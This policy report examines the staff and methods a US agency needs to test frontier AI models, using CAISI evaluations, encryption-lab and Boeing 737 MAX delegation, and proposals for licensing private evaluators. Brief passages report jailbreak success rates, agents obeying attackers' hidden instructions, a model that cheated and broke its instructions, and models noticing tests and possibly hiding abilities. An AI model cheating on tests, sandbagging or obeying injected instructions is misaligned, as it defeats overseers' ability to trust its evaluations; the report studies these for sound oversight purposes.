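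Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built DualChem, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale has a commercial interest because it sells such tests, but PortBench supports his point. Some tests also require knowledge that the center lacks. The Institute for Progress expects the center to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with the Energy and Homeland Security departments. That work has to start before a developer reports that a model is ready.

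An agency could also choose tests that produce the result it wants. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, in April, it committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand. Tests that have become too easy are a harmless but common waste of time. GLM-5.2 and the four models in its results table all scored at least 95 percent on each of three mathematics benchmarks, so those benchmarks do little to distinguish them.

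### Getting the model to show its full ability

Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability elicitation. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. For GLM-5.2, the center used the developer's recommended settings and a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. The center also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had installed the model correctly.

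For longer tasks, the evaluator needs an agent scaffold, which is software that lets a model use tools and passes the results back to it. The center controls the scaffold and limits the tokens each model may use, so that every model gets the same chance. A low limit saves money but may stop a model shortly before it would have succeeded. On one public software benchmark, the center's scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and it thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, scaffold and token limits.

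Even the center's own results can differ. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the center's July assessment and 24 percent in the joint assessment with Britain that NIST published that month. The two runs probably differed in settings or scoring. If the law had set a limit of 23 percent, GLM-5.2 would have passed one test and failed the other. A regulator would have to specify the settings in the standard and allow them to be changed when a better way of running models appears.

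Computing often costs less than staff time. In the joint assessment, models had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to break into a simulated company network, and Kimi K3 made ten attempts. Ten attempts at that limit would use a billion tokens, which would cost $3,480 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens. One federal technical employee costs about $8,000 a week, assuming $350,000 a year and 44 working weeks. The best American models cost several times as much per token, but an engineer who spends three weeks trying different scaffolds may still cost more than the attempts.

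### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators have to read what a model did to find out how it got its score. The Institute for Progress describes them reading through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it guessed the answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

In October 2026, the private evaluator Irregular published tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. Pogorelec (2026) reported the results in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The model succeeded at multistage attacks, but in separate evaluations it violated its instructions, which readers could not have learned from its scores alone.

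Heron succeeded on 240 of its 800 tasks. At 15 minutes per transcript, one specialist could read the successes in 60 hours, or a week and a half, but correcting mistakes found there can only lower the score. Heron may also have failed some tasks because a server was down or because it ran out of tokens, and correcting those results would raise the score. To look for both kinds of mistake, the specialist would have to read all 800 transcripts, which takes 200 hours, or five weeks, longer than the government's 30-day window. A second reader is needed to check whether people agree about what counts as cheating, and that doubles the hours.

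### Comparing with a baseline

CAISI mostly compares models with other models. It fits the results of many benchmarks to the ability-and-difficulty formula described earlier and puts all the models on one scale. A 400-point advantage multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by

10^(*d*/400)

In the center's April evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

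A regulator cannot tell from a ranking whether any of the models is dangerous. If the leading models can already break into a hospital's network, a model eight months behind them may be able to as well. To judge the danger, an evaluator needs to know what people can do without the model. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into the network in the joint assessment, so timing ten experts would take about 200 hours of skilled work, and each new simulation would need its own measurements. Human baselines take a long time to measure, but unlike rankings they remain useful for years, because human hackers improve more slowly than models.

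### Reporting

The developer needs a report with enough detail to fix a weakness, officials need to know whether the results are cause for concern, and the public version must leave out anything that would help an attacker. Agencies that supplied classified information have to approve the text.

The center's public reports are usefully cautious. They give margins of error, separate the developer's claims from the center's results and use "probably" where the evidence is incomplete. The administration has been less open about its voluntary testing framework. It declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

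### What the center's evaluations found

The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation was the last the center published before the reported halt in June. The other two evaluations in this table show how its approach differed before and afterward.

| | DeepSeek models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 30, 2025 | May 1, 2026 | July 23, 2026, with Britain |
| Tests | 19 benchmarks | 9 benchmarks in five subjects | 41 exploit tasks and a simulated network |
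| Ability | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark | About 8 months behind leading US models | Well below leading US models in hacking |
| Safeguards | 94% of malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | No results published | Did not prevent attempted attacks |

The 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of requests that used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, while the American models answered 8 percent. DeepSeek's agents were also 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions, although the ratio does not show how often this happened.

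Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates." They did show a large American lead at the time, but some soon went out of date. In September 2025, an American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. A government that bases policy on such evaluations has to repeat them every few months.

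The April evaluation is the clearest example of why governments should not rely on developers' own scores. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. On the center's tests, including two that were not public, it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The center estimated V4 Pro's score on its cybersecurity benchmark from only some of the tasks, so that result is less certain than the others.

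Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench but never achieved the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

The center then evaluated GLM-5.3 and on September 17 ranked it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got around the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

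### British testing practice

In late 2024, the American and British institutes, then under their earlier names, jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The tests covered biology, cybersecurity and software development. The two still share tools, and the American center runs many of its tests on Inspect, a free evaluation program that the British institute developed.

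UK AISI measures particular hacking skills with narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, and uses "cyber ranges" to test whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a simulated network. A model that solves hard single tasks may still lose track of its plan on a network of 20 machines.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that, on the narrow tasks, models completed under 9 percent of those at apprentice level in 2023 and about 50 percent in 2025. A model also completed an expert-level task for the first time in 2025. The institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. But finding one took them about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

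Models are also finding the ranges easier. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's long simulated attacks, after Mythos Preview (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). By August 2026, at least five models had completed the 32-step attack that Kimi K3 faced. The institute will soon need a harder simulation to tell the best models apart.

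### Short windows, suspicious models and real networks

The center finished its work on GLM-5.2 within the 30 days that the June order allows for a covered model, though the public report appeared on day 31. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out seven days after the model's release, but it was preliminary and covered only hacking. The report on GLM-5.3 took 34 days. None of these tests had a legal deadline. The center could presumably have worked faster, but it would have had to leave something out, most likely the transcripts or the search for better settings, because neither omission shows in the final score.

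Models can also recognize that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and humans scored 0.92. A model that notices a test may behave better than it would with a customer, or hide an ability that could delay its release. Evaluators can look for odd patterns, such as a model that solves hard tasks and fails easier ones of the same type, but they cannot rule out such behavior in a month.

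Results may also fail to carry over to real use. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path open. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone tells it to and gives it a way in. This doesn't show that K3 could attack a bank with a security team. The test may also understate the risk, because criminals aren't limited to ten attempts and can help a model when it gets stuck.

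### How many tests and how many people

A rough count of model releases helps estimate the staff needed for testing. Anthropic released at least six major models or model families in 2026: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI released at least GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6. The center also evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These 13 models exclude releases from Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, as well as OpenAI's other releases, so 20 a year is a conservative estimate for the whole field.

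Suppose each model needs testing in four areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and the ability to act without supervision. Neither the center nor the Institute for Progress publishes the staff time for one test. Two people working for three weeks, roughly the time that GLM-5.2 took, would make six staff-weeks per area. The workload is then

models × areas × staff-weeks per area

and dividing by 44 working weeks gives the number of full-time evaluators.

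| Case | Staff-weeks a year | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models, 6 staff-weeks per area | 312 | 7 |
| 20 models, 6 staff-weeks per area | 480 | 11 |
| The same, with a full retest for one model in four | 600 | 14 |
| 20 models, 12 staff-weeks per area | 960 | 22 |

If ten of the center's employees run tests while the others build tests, write guidelines and manage agreements, those ten can supply 440 staff-weeks a year. That is slightly too little for 20 models and less than half of what the deeper tests would need. The center's record suggests these assumptions are realistic. It completed more than 40 evaluations in the 21 months after its first agreements with developers, or about 23 a year. With ten people running tests, that is about 19 staff-weeks per evaluation, compared with 24 in the calculation, though some of the evaluations may have covered only one area.

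The yearly average doesn't show the worst problem, which is that developers choose their own release dates. Finishing 24 staff-weeks of work in 30 days takes about six people. Two models in the same month take 12 people, more than the center has for testing, and a third would need staff from every other team. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out within a 60-day period.

The larger center that the Institute for Progress proposes would have about 39 people for monitoring and testing, or 1,716 staff-weeks. They could test 20 models in depth and still have time for retests. But the SAFE AI Act would also cover models that companies use only internally. If each public release had one internal predecessor, the deeper tests would take 1,920 staff-weeks, more than even this center would have.

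### How much AI tools could help

The center already uses AI in its testing. Models grade other models' answers to malicious requests, and an automated system searches for the hijacking attacks most likely to work on a particular model.

The saving depends on how much of the work the tools can do. If they speed up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *s*, the remaining time is

old time × (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

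Suppose half of Heron's 24 staff-weeks goes into reading transcripts and searching for attacks, and AI makes that half five times faster. The test would then take 14.4 staff-weeks, and 20 such tests would need between six and seven evaluators instead of 11. However fast the AI became, the other 12 staff-weeks of negotiating access, designing tests and deciding what the results mean would remain.

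People also have to check the tool. If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen transcripts that the tool marked as honest and find no cheating, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3/*n* of all the transcripts it marked as honest contain cheating. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, they have to read 300 transcripts, which takes one person almost two working weeks at 15 minutes each. They should repeat the check when the tool or the type of cheating changes, but would not need to for every model.

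Choosing a supplier is also awkward, because the best AI for reading Heron's transcripts may come from Alder or one of its competitors. The center could use tools from two different companies and have people read the cases where they disagree, although both tools may miss the same problem.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who already work inside a company can start before the 30-day window opens, as the SAFE AI Act proposes. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this approach. It placed its first resident inspectors at power plants shortly before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and extended the program to every operating plant afterward. Most sites have at least two inspectors. They work at the plant every day, read its logs, watch maintenance and tests, and report to an NRC regional office, which sends specialists when a problem needs more expertise.

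Federal rules give resident inspectors at nuclear plants much better access than CAISI gets from its voluntary agreements. The plant's owner has to provide a free office and let the inspectors go wherever regular employees with the same clearance and training can go. The owner is not allowed to warn staff that an inspector is coming. To keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect, the NRC normally moves them to another site within seven years.

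Stationing inspectors at a nuclear plant helps only if they understand the evidence they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had known about acid deposits but did not follow them up.

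A resident evaluator at Alder could see Heron months before its release, learn which teams were already using it and check that the company had not changed it after the test. But a nuclear inspector compares a plant with its license and written procedures, and the plant's owner needs approval for important design changes. AI developers have no comparable license, and they may change a model every week. Resident evaluators would need standards to apply and specialists elsewhere to run the tests.

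Placing two residents at each of five companies would take ten people, or between a third and half of the center's staff. The residents would work beside people who earn several times as much and might offer them a job. Seven years would be too long for the post, because a resident's technical knowledge would go out of date unless they regularly returned to testing. If residents moved every two years, the center would have to train five new ones a year and find work for the five who came back.

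## Testing by outside evaluators and the staff needed to supervise them

An agency that cannot hire enough testers can let outside evaluators do the testing and keep a smaller staff to supervise them. Under this arrangement, called delegation, the agency accredits evaluators to test products against its standard. Agency staff review the evaluators' reports, audit their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. NIST supervises private encryption-testing laboratories this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees approve much of their own companies' work. Both programs had plenty of testers but too few federal experts to check their work.

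### NIST's encryption laboratories

Encryption that protects sensitive federal data must meet the FIPS 140-3 standard. A company that wants to sell encryption products for this use first hires an accredited laboratory to test the cryptographic module, the hardware or software that does the encrypting. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then decide whether to accept the laboratory's findings (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*).

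The laboratory sends its evidence with a signed letter recommending approval. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, government staff check the package briefly for gaps and assign reviewers, who start when they have time. The reviewers send back one combined set of comments. The laboratory answers them, sometimes after more tests, and both sides hold a final review before NIST issues the certificate.

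The laboratories are much faster than the government. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from a testing company, put the actual testing at two to four months and the wait for the government at 13 to 15 months. There were 23 laboratories but only about 15 people in the whole American and Canadian program. In late September 2025, 236 modules were in the government's part of the process, and the program had issued just seven certificates in August and September. At a steady pace, the average time in the process is

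modules in process ÷ certificates issued per month

At 3.5 certificates a month, a new module would have waited more than five years. Accrediting more laboratories would only have made the queue longer.

Reviews were slow because NIST's staff, often junior, had to read hundreds of pages of technical documents, including PDF files that computers could not search, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The delay can also harm security because a certificate covers a particular version of a module, so an agency may have to keep using an old version while a corrected one waits for approval.

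### Three attempts to shorten the queue

NIST began accepting modules for review under the current standard in 2022. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, it had finished only 19 by the spring of 2024, and the average wait had risen from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 in May 2024. NIST then offered interim certificates for modules that laboratories had submitted before January 1, 2024. These lasted two years instead of five, and reviewers looked at the evidence less closely. *The NCCoE’s Automation of CMVP*, by the testing laboratory atsec, describes the result as "reduced assurance." Lawlor thought the interim certificates had not shortened waits much.

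In October 2025, NIST told the laboratories that it would review some simpler modules, such as software at the lowest security level, in less depth. It aimed to cut the queue to six months by the end of the year and eliminate it by mid-2026.

NIST is also automating part of the review. Celi and colleagues describe software that identifies which requirements apply to a module and shows the laboratory which evidence is missing before a reviewer has to ask for it. NIST (2026) published a draft guide to this system in April. Some evidence still needs a human reader. The project started with simple software modules because they are the easiest to standardize.

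By early 2026, the backlog had fallen to about six months, although the 30 most recent validations had taken 348 days on average. The program's manager, David Hawes, told CyberScoop that this progress was "in spite of the loss" of staff. The NIST laboratory that includes the program had lost 89 people in a year, and 289 remained.

The queue has since nearly disappeared. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 24, 2026, includes 174 modules. Only 12 were waiting for a reviewer, eight of them for less than a month. About 70 were under review, and about 50 were back with the laboratories. If the program still has 15 people, each has nearly five open reviews, so some of these modules are probably still waiting for their reviewer's attention.

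Two cases illustrate the improvement. An Intel module that entered the queue in June 2025 spent 250 of its 341 days waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module*. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that the company SafeLogic submitted a module on May 19, 2026. That module had reached the comment stage by November 18. Six months is a good result for encryption, but Alder could have replaced Heron in that time.

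### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA has delegated work to industry for more than 50 years. It used to appoint individual engineers at a manufacturer, who each dealt with a contact at the agency. Under a program it created in 2005, the manufacturer appoints and manages these engineers itself. They decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets the agency's rules, while the manufacturer pays them.

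The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new MCAS software could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board. The most detailed official account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It draws on a review by several countries' aviation authorities and on the work of the Transportation Department's inspector general.

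The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The office oversaw about 1,500 Boeing representatives, or more than 60 for each engineer. Two technical employees covered each Boeing aircraft program, and some of these employees were new. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91.

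The FAA at first reviewed the safety documents on the MCAS software itself, then delegated the task. The international review concluded that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have seen that it could overpower the other flight controls. They lacked those details partly because Boeing's representatives did not share them. In 2013 one representative approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. An internal email warned that calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing later disputed the committee's reading of this episode.

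In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing decided that repeated activation did not violate any requirement. Nobody told the FAA about the concern, and no rule required them to. Reporting it voluntarily would also have been difficult, because Boeing's procedures let representatives contact the agency only on narrow technical questions, and they had to go through their managers to reach its experts.

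Those managers also had influence over their careers. In a November 2016 Boeing survey of the representatives, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At the FAA, senior managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor, for example on the protection of the 737 MAX's rudder cables, and more engineers would not have solved that problem. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons" in a survey that only a quarter of the agency's safety staff answered.

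In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no good way to work out how many supervisors it needed. The agency's audits often turned up paperwork errors instead of safety problems. In February 2017, three unions argued that the FAA was moving experts away from early reviews and toward audits after approval, when any mistakes would already be in aircraft that were flying.

Delegation did not always work this badly. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The committee staff examined only Boeing's program. Its original idea was sensible, because having Boeing approve familiar, low-risk parts would let the FAA concentrate on new and dangerous ones. However, the FAA also delegated approval of MCAS, which was both new and dangerous.

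### The 2020 reform

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and assign advisers these people can contact directly. Company supervisors who interfere with their work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA may not delegate approval of these systems until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

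These changes add work for the FAA. If examining one candidate takes half a day, approving 1,500 people takes 750 working days, or more than three years of one employee's time. The act also authorized money for engineers, inspectors and specialists in software and human behavior.

Company representatives continued to face pressure. A whistleblower's account published by the Senate Commerce Committee describes an engineer who had to test General Electric engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass the same tests. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 act found that Boeing's reorganization left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the order in which they furloughed employees.

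The FAA has also taken back work it had delegated. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and FAA inspectors issued the certificates until September 2025, when the agency let Boeing resume part of the work. An agency without enough inspectors would have had to stop deliveries to do this.

| | Encryption modules | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested or approved | 23 accredited laboratories | About 1,500 Boeing employees |
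| Federal staff | About 15, including Canadians | 45, including 24 engineers |
| What federal staff reviewed | Every laboratory's evidence | A shrinking share of the tasks |
| Main failure | Average waits of up to two years | FAA experts did not know how MCAS worked |

Products waited because NIST's small staff insisted on reading everything. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without such a delay, but it knew too little about the plane. An AI agency with a 30-day window before release could not let reports wait for a year, so it would be tempted to approve systems it knew too little about, as the FAA did.

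The two cases give no fixed ratio of supervisors to testers. The number of modules mostly determines NIST's workload, which better software can reduce. At the FAA, the number of difficult subjects mattered more, because one engineer who understood MCAS would have been more useful than ten who could only check paperwork.

### Private AI evaluators in 2026

A few private organizations already test frontier models. METR, a California nonprofit with a few dozen employees, measures how well models carry out long tasks without help. It relies on donations and does not charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits from them. Irregular, the company that tested GLM-5.3, sells security testing to developers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Scale AI, which built the DualChem benchmark for CAISSI, is much larger, but Meta bought 49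 percent of it in 2025. That stake would make it an odd choice to test models from Meta or its competitors.

Other organizations mainly support the field. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, planned to have 14 employees and to develop standards for audits instead of conducting them. In Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Brundage compared AI evaluators with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of publicly traded companies. That board had around 900 employees in 2024, probably more than all the independent organizations that test frontier models combined.

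The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, wrote in *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) concludes that no public or private institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. It suggests combining organizations with different strengths, such as RAND, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specializes in civil rights.

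Developers decide how much these evaluators can see. In 2025, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5 about four weeks before its release, and METR could read the model's full reasoning. This was generous access for a voluntary arrangement, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public report. In Europe, a code of practice under the EU's AI Act expects developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

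### Pay, growth and the shortage of experts

A private evaluator can offer a competitive salary, hire foreign citizens and recruit someone within weeks, while CAISSI has to follow federal rules on all three. Private evaluators can also specialize. For example, a company with eight good biologists could test every developer's models for biological risks.

Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies and tests AI systems, said at Fathom's briefing that independent evaluation may be the most efficient intervention his organization has identified. He argued that developers respond quickly to incentives, so they are likely to become safe if someone can clearly define what "safe" means. That condition is demanding, and private evaluators need such a standard as much as federal ones do.

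Employing evaluators privately does not by itself create more experts. Testing 20 models a year takes about 11 full-time evaluators, whoever pays them. If two competing firms each keep a full team ready for busy months, the country needs more evaluators than it would with a single federal team. Higher pay at these firms could attract engineers who now work for developers, which would help, but it could also attract CAISSI's own staff. A federal reviewer who can double her salary by joining a firm she supervises may be reluctant to criticize it.

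The shortage is already urgent because six companies have promised the SI Force to hire external auditors by December 31. If each auditor needs a team of ten, the companies will need 60 people at once, at least twice CAISSI's whole staff. Some will probably turn to accounting or consulting firms, which know how to audit a company's procedures but have little experience testing whether a model can break into a network.

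### Evaluator shopping and dependence on clients

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. It may not even need one. Suppose Heron's true success rate is 25.25 percent, slightly above the legal limit of 25, and each evaluator tests it on its own random set of 800 tasks. By chance, about 43.5 percent of honest evaluators would measure a rate below 25 percent. If Alder privately hires three of them and submits only the best result, its chance of passing is

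1 − 0.565³ ≈ 0.82

A rule can prevent this cheaply by requiring Alder to register every evaluation with the agency before it starts, and requiring the evaluator to send the results to the agency and Alder at the same time. The rule would not help if Alder hired a firm with a reputation for weak tests.

Evaluators depend on repeat business. There are only about five frontier developers, so a firm that works for two of them could lose half its income by failing one developer's model. Anthropic's draft bill would forbid payments that depend on the result, but a developer could still pay the agreed fee and hire another firm to evaluate its next model.

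Accountants have long had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting scandal, and in 2002 Congress created the oversight board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, a section of the same 2024 publication on AI accountability, describes this system as "relatively effective" despite criticism.

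However, investors can sue financial auditors, who apply accounting rules that took decades to develop. An AI evaluator that approves a dangerous model may be able to point out that no agreed test existed.

### How governments would license evaluators

Independent verification organizations are meant to be more trustworthy than a consultant the developer picks, because a government decides which organizations qualify. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would require them to be licensed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*. CAISI would issue the licenses, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act also rely on private verifiers.

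California moved ahead of Congress in 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a voluntary framework for verification organizations from January 1, 2027. These organizations will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency will direct the work and convene groups to identify safety standards. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors with rules on independence and transparency.

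Virginia was more cautious. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) originally proposed a state licensing scheme, but before enacting it, legislators amended it to ask only that a commission study whether such a scheme was feasible and whether a state agency could run it. The report is due on November 1, 2026. The second question is worth studying because a state information technology office may know even less about frontier models than CAISSI does.

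A serious licensing exam for outside evaluators would require the agency to know the right answers. NIST staff could, for example, plant a hidden weakness in a model, give the model to each applicant, and license only those who found it. They would need a new weakness for each round, because applicants would tell others what they had found. Checking résumés and written procedures is much easier, but a firm with excellent procedures can still miss an important behavior in a model.

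The license would also have to cover security. An evaluator with deep access to five developers' models would be an attractive target for foreign spies and criminals. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends requiring evaluators to have strong internal security and a record of finding flaws in models. These requirements would exclude some small nonprofits and university groups unless the government gave them a secure place to work.

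### The clearinghouse proposal

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal body between developers and evaluators. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, supervise them, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor examines which company. An auditor could fail a developer's system without losing the next contract to test that developer's work, because the developer would have no say in who got it.

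There is good evidence that this kind of arrangement changes what auditors report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe an experiment with 473 polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Most factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as the law provided. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

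The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the assignment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than testing a frontier model. A technician can repeat a pollution reading in an afternoon, while a full repeat of Heron's test takes 24 staff-weeks. If the repeated measurements caused most of the improvement in Gujarat, a clearinghouse would need a considerable technical staff of its own.

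The fees are a weaker part of the proposal because they would be voluntary. Alder could decline to pay and keep hiring its own evaluator. Careful companies would then fund a system that careless ones avoid. Congress could fix this by making the fee and the audit compulsory. A pooled fund would also help new evaluators by letting them hire people before they have a client.

The federation prefers private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be under federal oversight, so a White House that wanted an easy result for one company could press the clearinghouse to assign a friendly auditor or delay accrediting a strict one. Random assignment among qualified firms would make this harder, but it works only if each subject has several such firms, and for biological risks there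 may be only two or three.

### The staff to supervise AI evaluators

Suppose private firms test 20 models a year and CAISSI supervises them. For each model, its staff spend three weeks reading the report and a sample of transcripts. They fully repeat the tests of four models, at 24 staff-weeks each, and spend six weeks a year inspecting each of eight licensed firms. The total is

20 × 3 + 4 × 24 + 8 × 6 = 204 staff-weeks

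or between four and five people, compared with 11 if CAISSI did all the testing itself. The number of weeks per task is a guess, but repeating even a few tests clearly accounts for much of the work.

Five people would not be enough in practice, because hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and autonomous behavior each need two specialists so that one can check the other's work. The minimum is therefore eight, not counting lawyers and managers. At this scale, delegation would reduce the number of experts the government needs by only about three. At the same rates, testing 100 models a year would require about 55 evaluators if CAISSI did everything itself and about 19 if it supervised outside firms, assuming there were still eight of them. Delegation therefore makes more sense for the many companies that adapt or deploy AI than for the five that build the most capable models.

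Repeating one test in five would also be slow to expose a bad evaluator. A firm that submits three misleading reports a year has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) that CAISSI repeats none of those tests. CAISSI could improve its odds by repeating tests with results close to the limit or from firms it has reason to doubt, while keeping some checks random so that no firm can count on avoiding them.

CAISSI should also keep some tests for itself, such as those that use classified information about weapons and those for new kinds of risk for which no firm has a proven method. The FAA intended to keep the equivalent work on aircraft but gradually delegated it under time pressure. A statute could list the tests that CAISSI may not delegate, and require it to publish its reasons whenever it transfers any other test to a private firm during a review. Running its own tests would also keep CAISSI's specialists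 in practice, which matters because someone who has not run a test for three years will have trouble recognizing a bad one.

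## Enforcing a standard: investigation, orders and court review

A testing center can publish a bad result as soon as the test ends. To turn that result into an order that holds up in court, an agency also has to preserve its evidence, let the developer respond and explain its decision well enough to satisfy a judge. That work requires investigators and lawyers, and CAISSI has no team of either. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has regulated car safety for more than fifty years, has both. In 2010, however, it had to borrow engineers from NASA to find out whether Toyota's electronics were making cars accelerate on their own.

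### From a bad result to an order

Heron's corrected score was 25.25 percent, just over the legal limit of 25. The details vary by statute, but most federal safety orders go through roughly these steps.

| Step | Work | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Repeat disputed tasks and decide whether the model breaches the standard | Evaluators |
| Record | Preserve the logs, test settings, model version and letters to and from the developer | Investigators, records staff |
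| Notice | Tell the developer what it did wrong, disclose the evidence and wait for an answer | Lawyers, evaluators |
| Decision | Weigh both sides and write down the reasons | A senior official, advisers who did not work on the case |
| Court review | Defend the order | Agency and Justice Department lawyers, technical witnesses |

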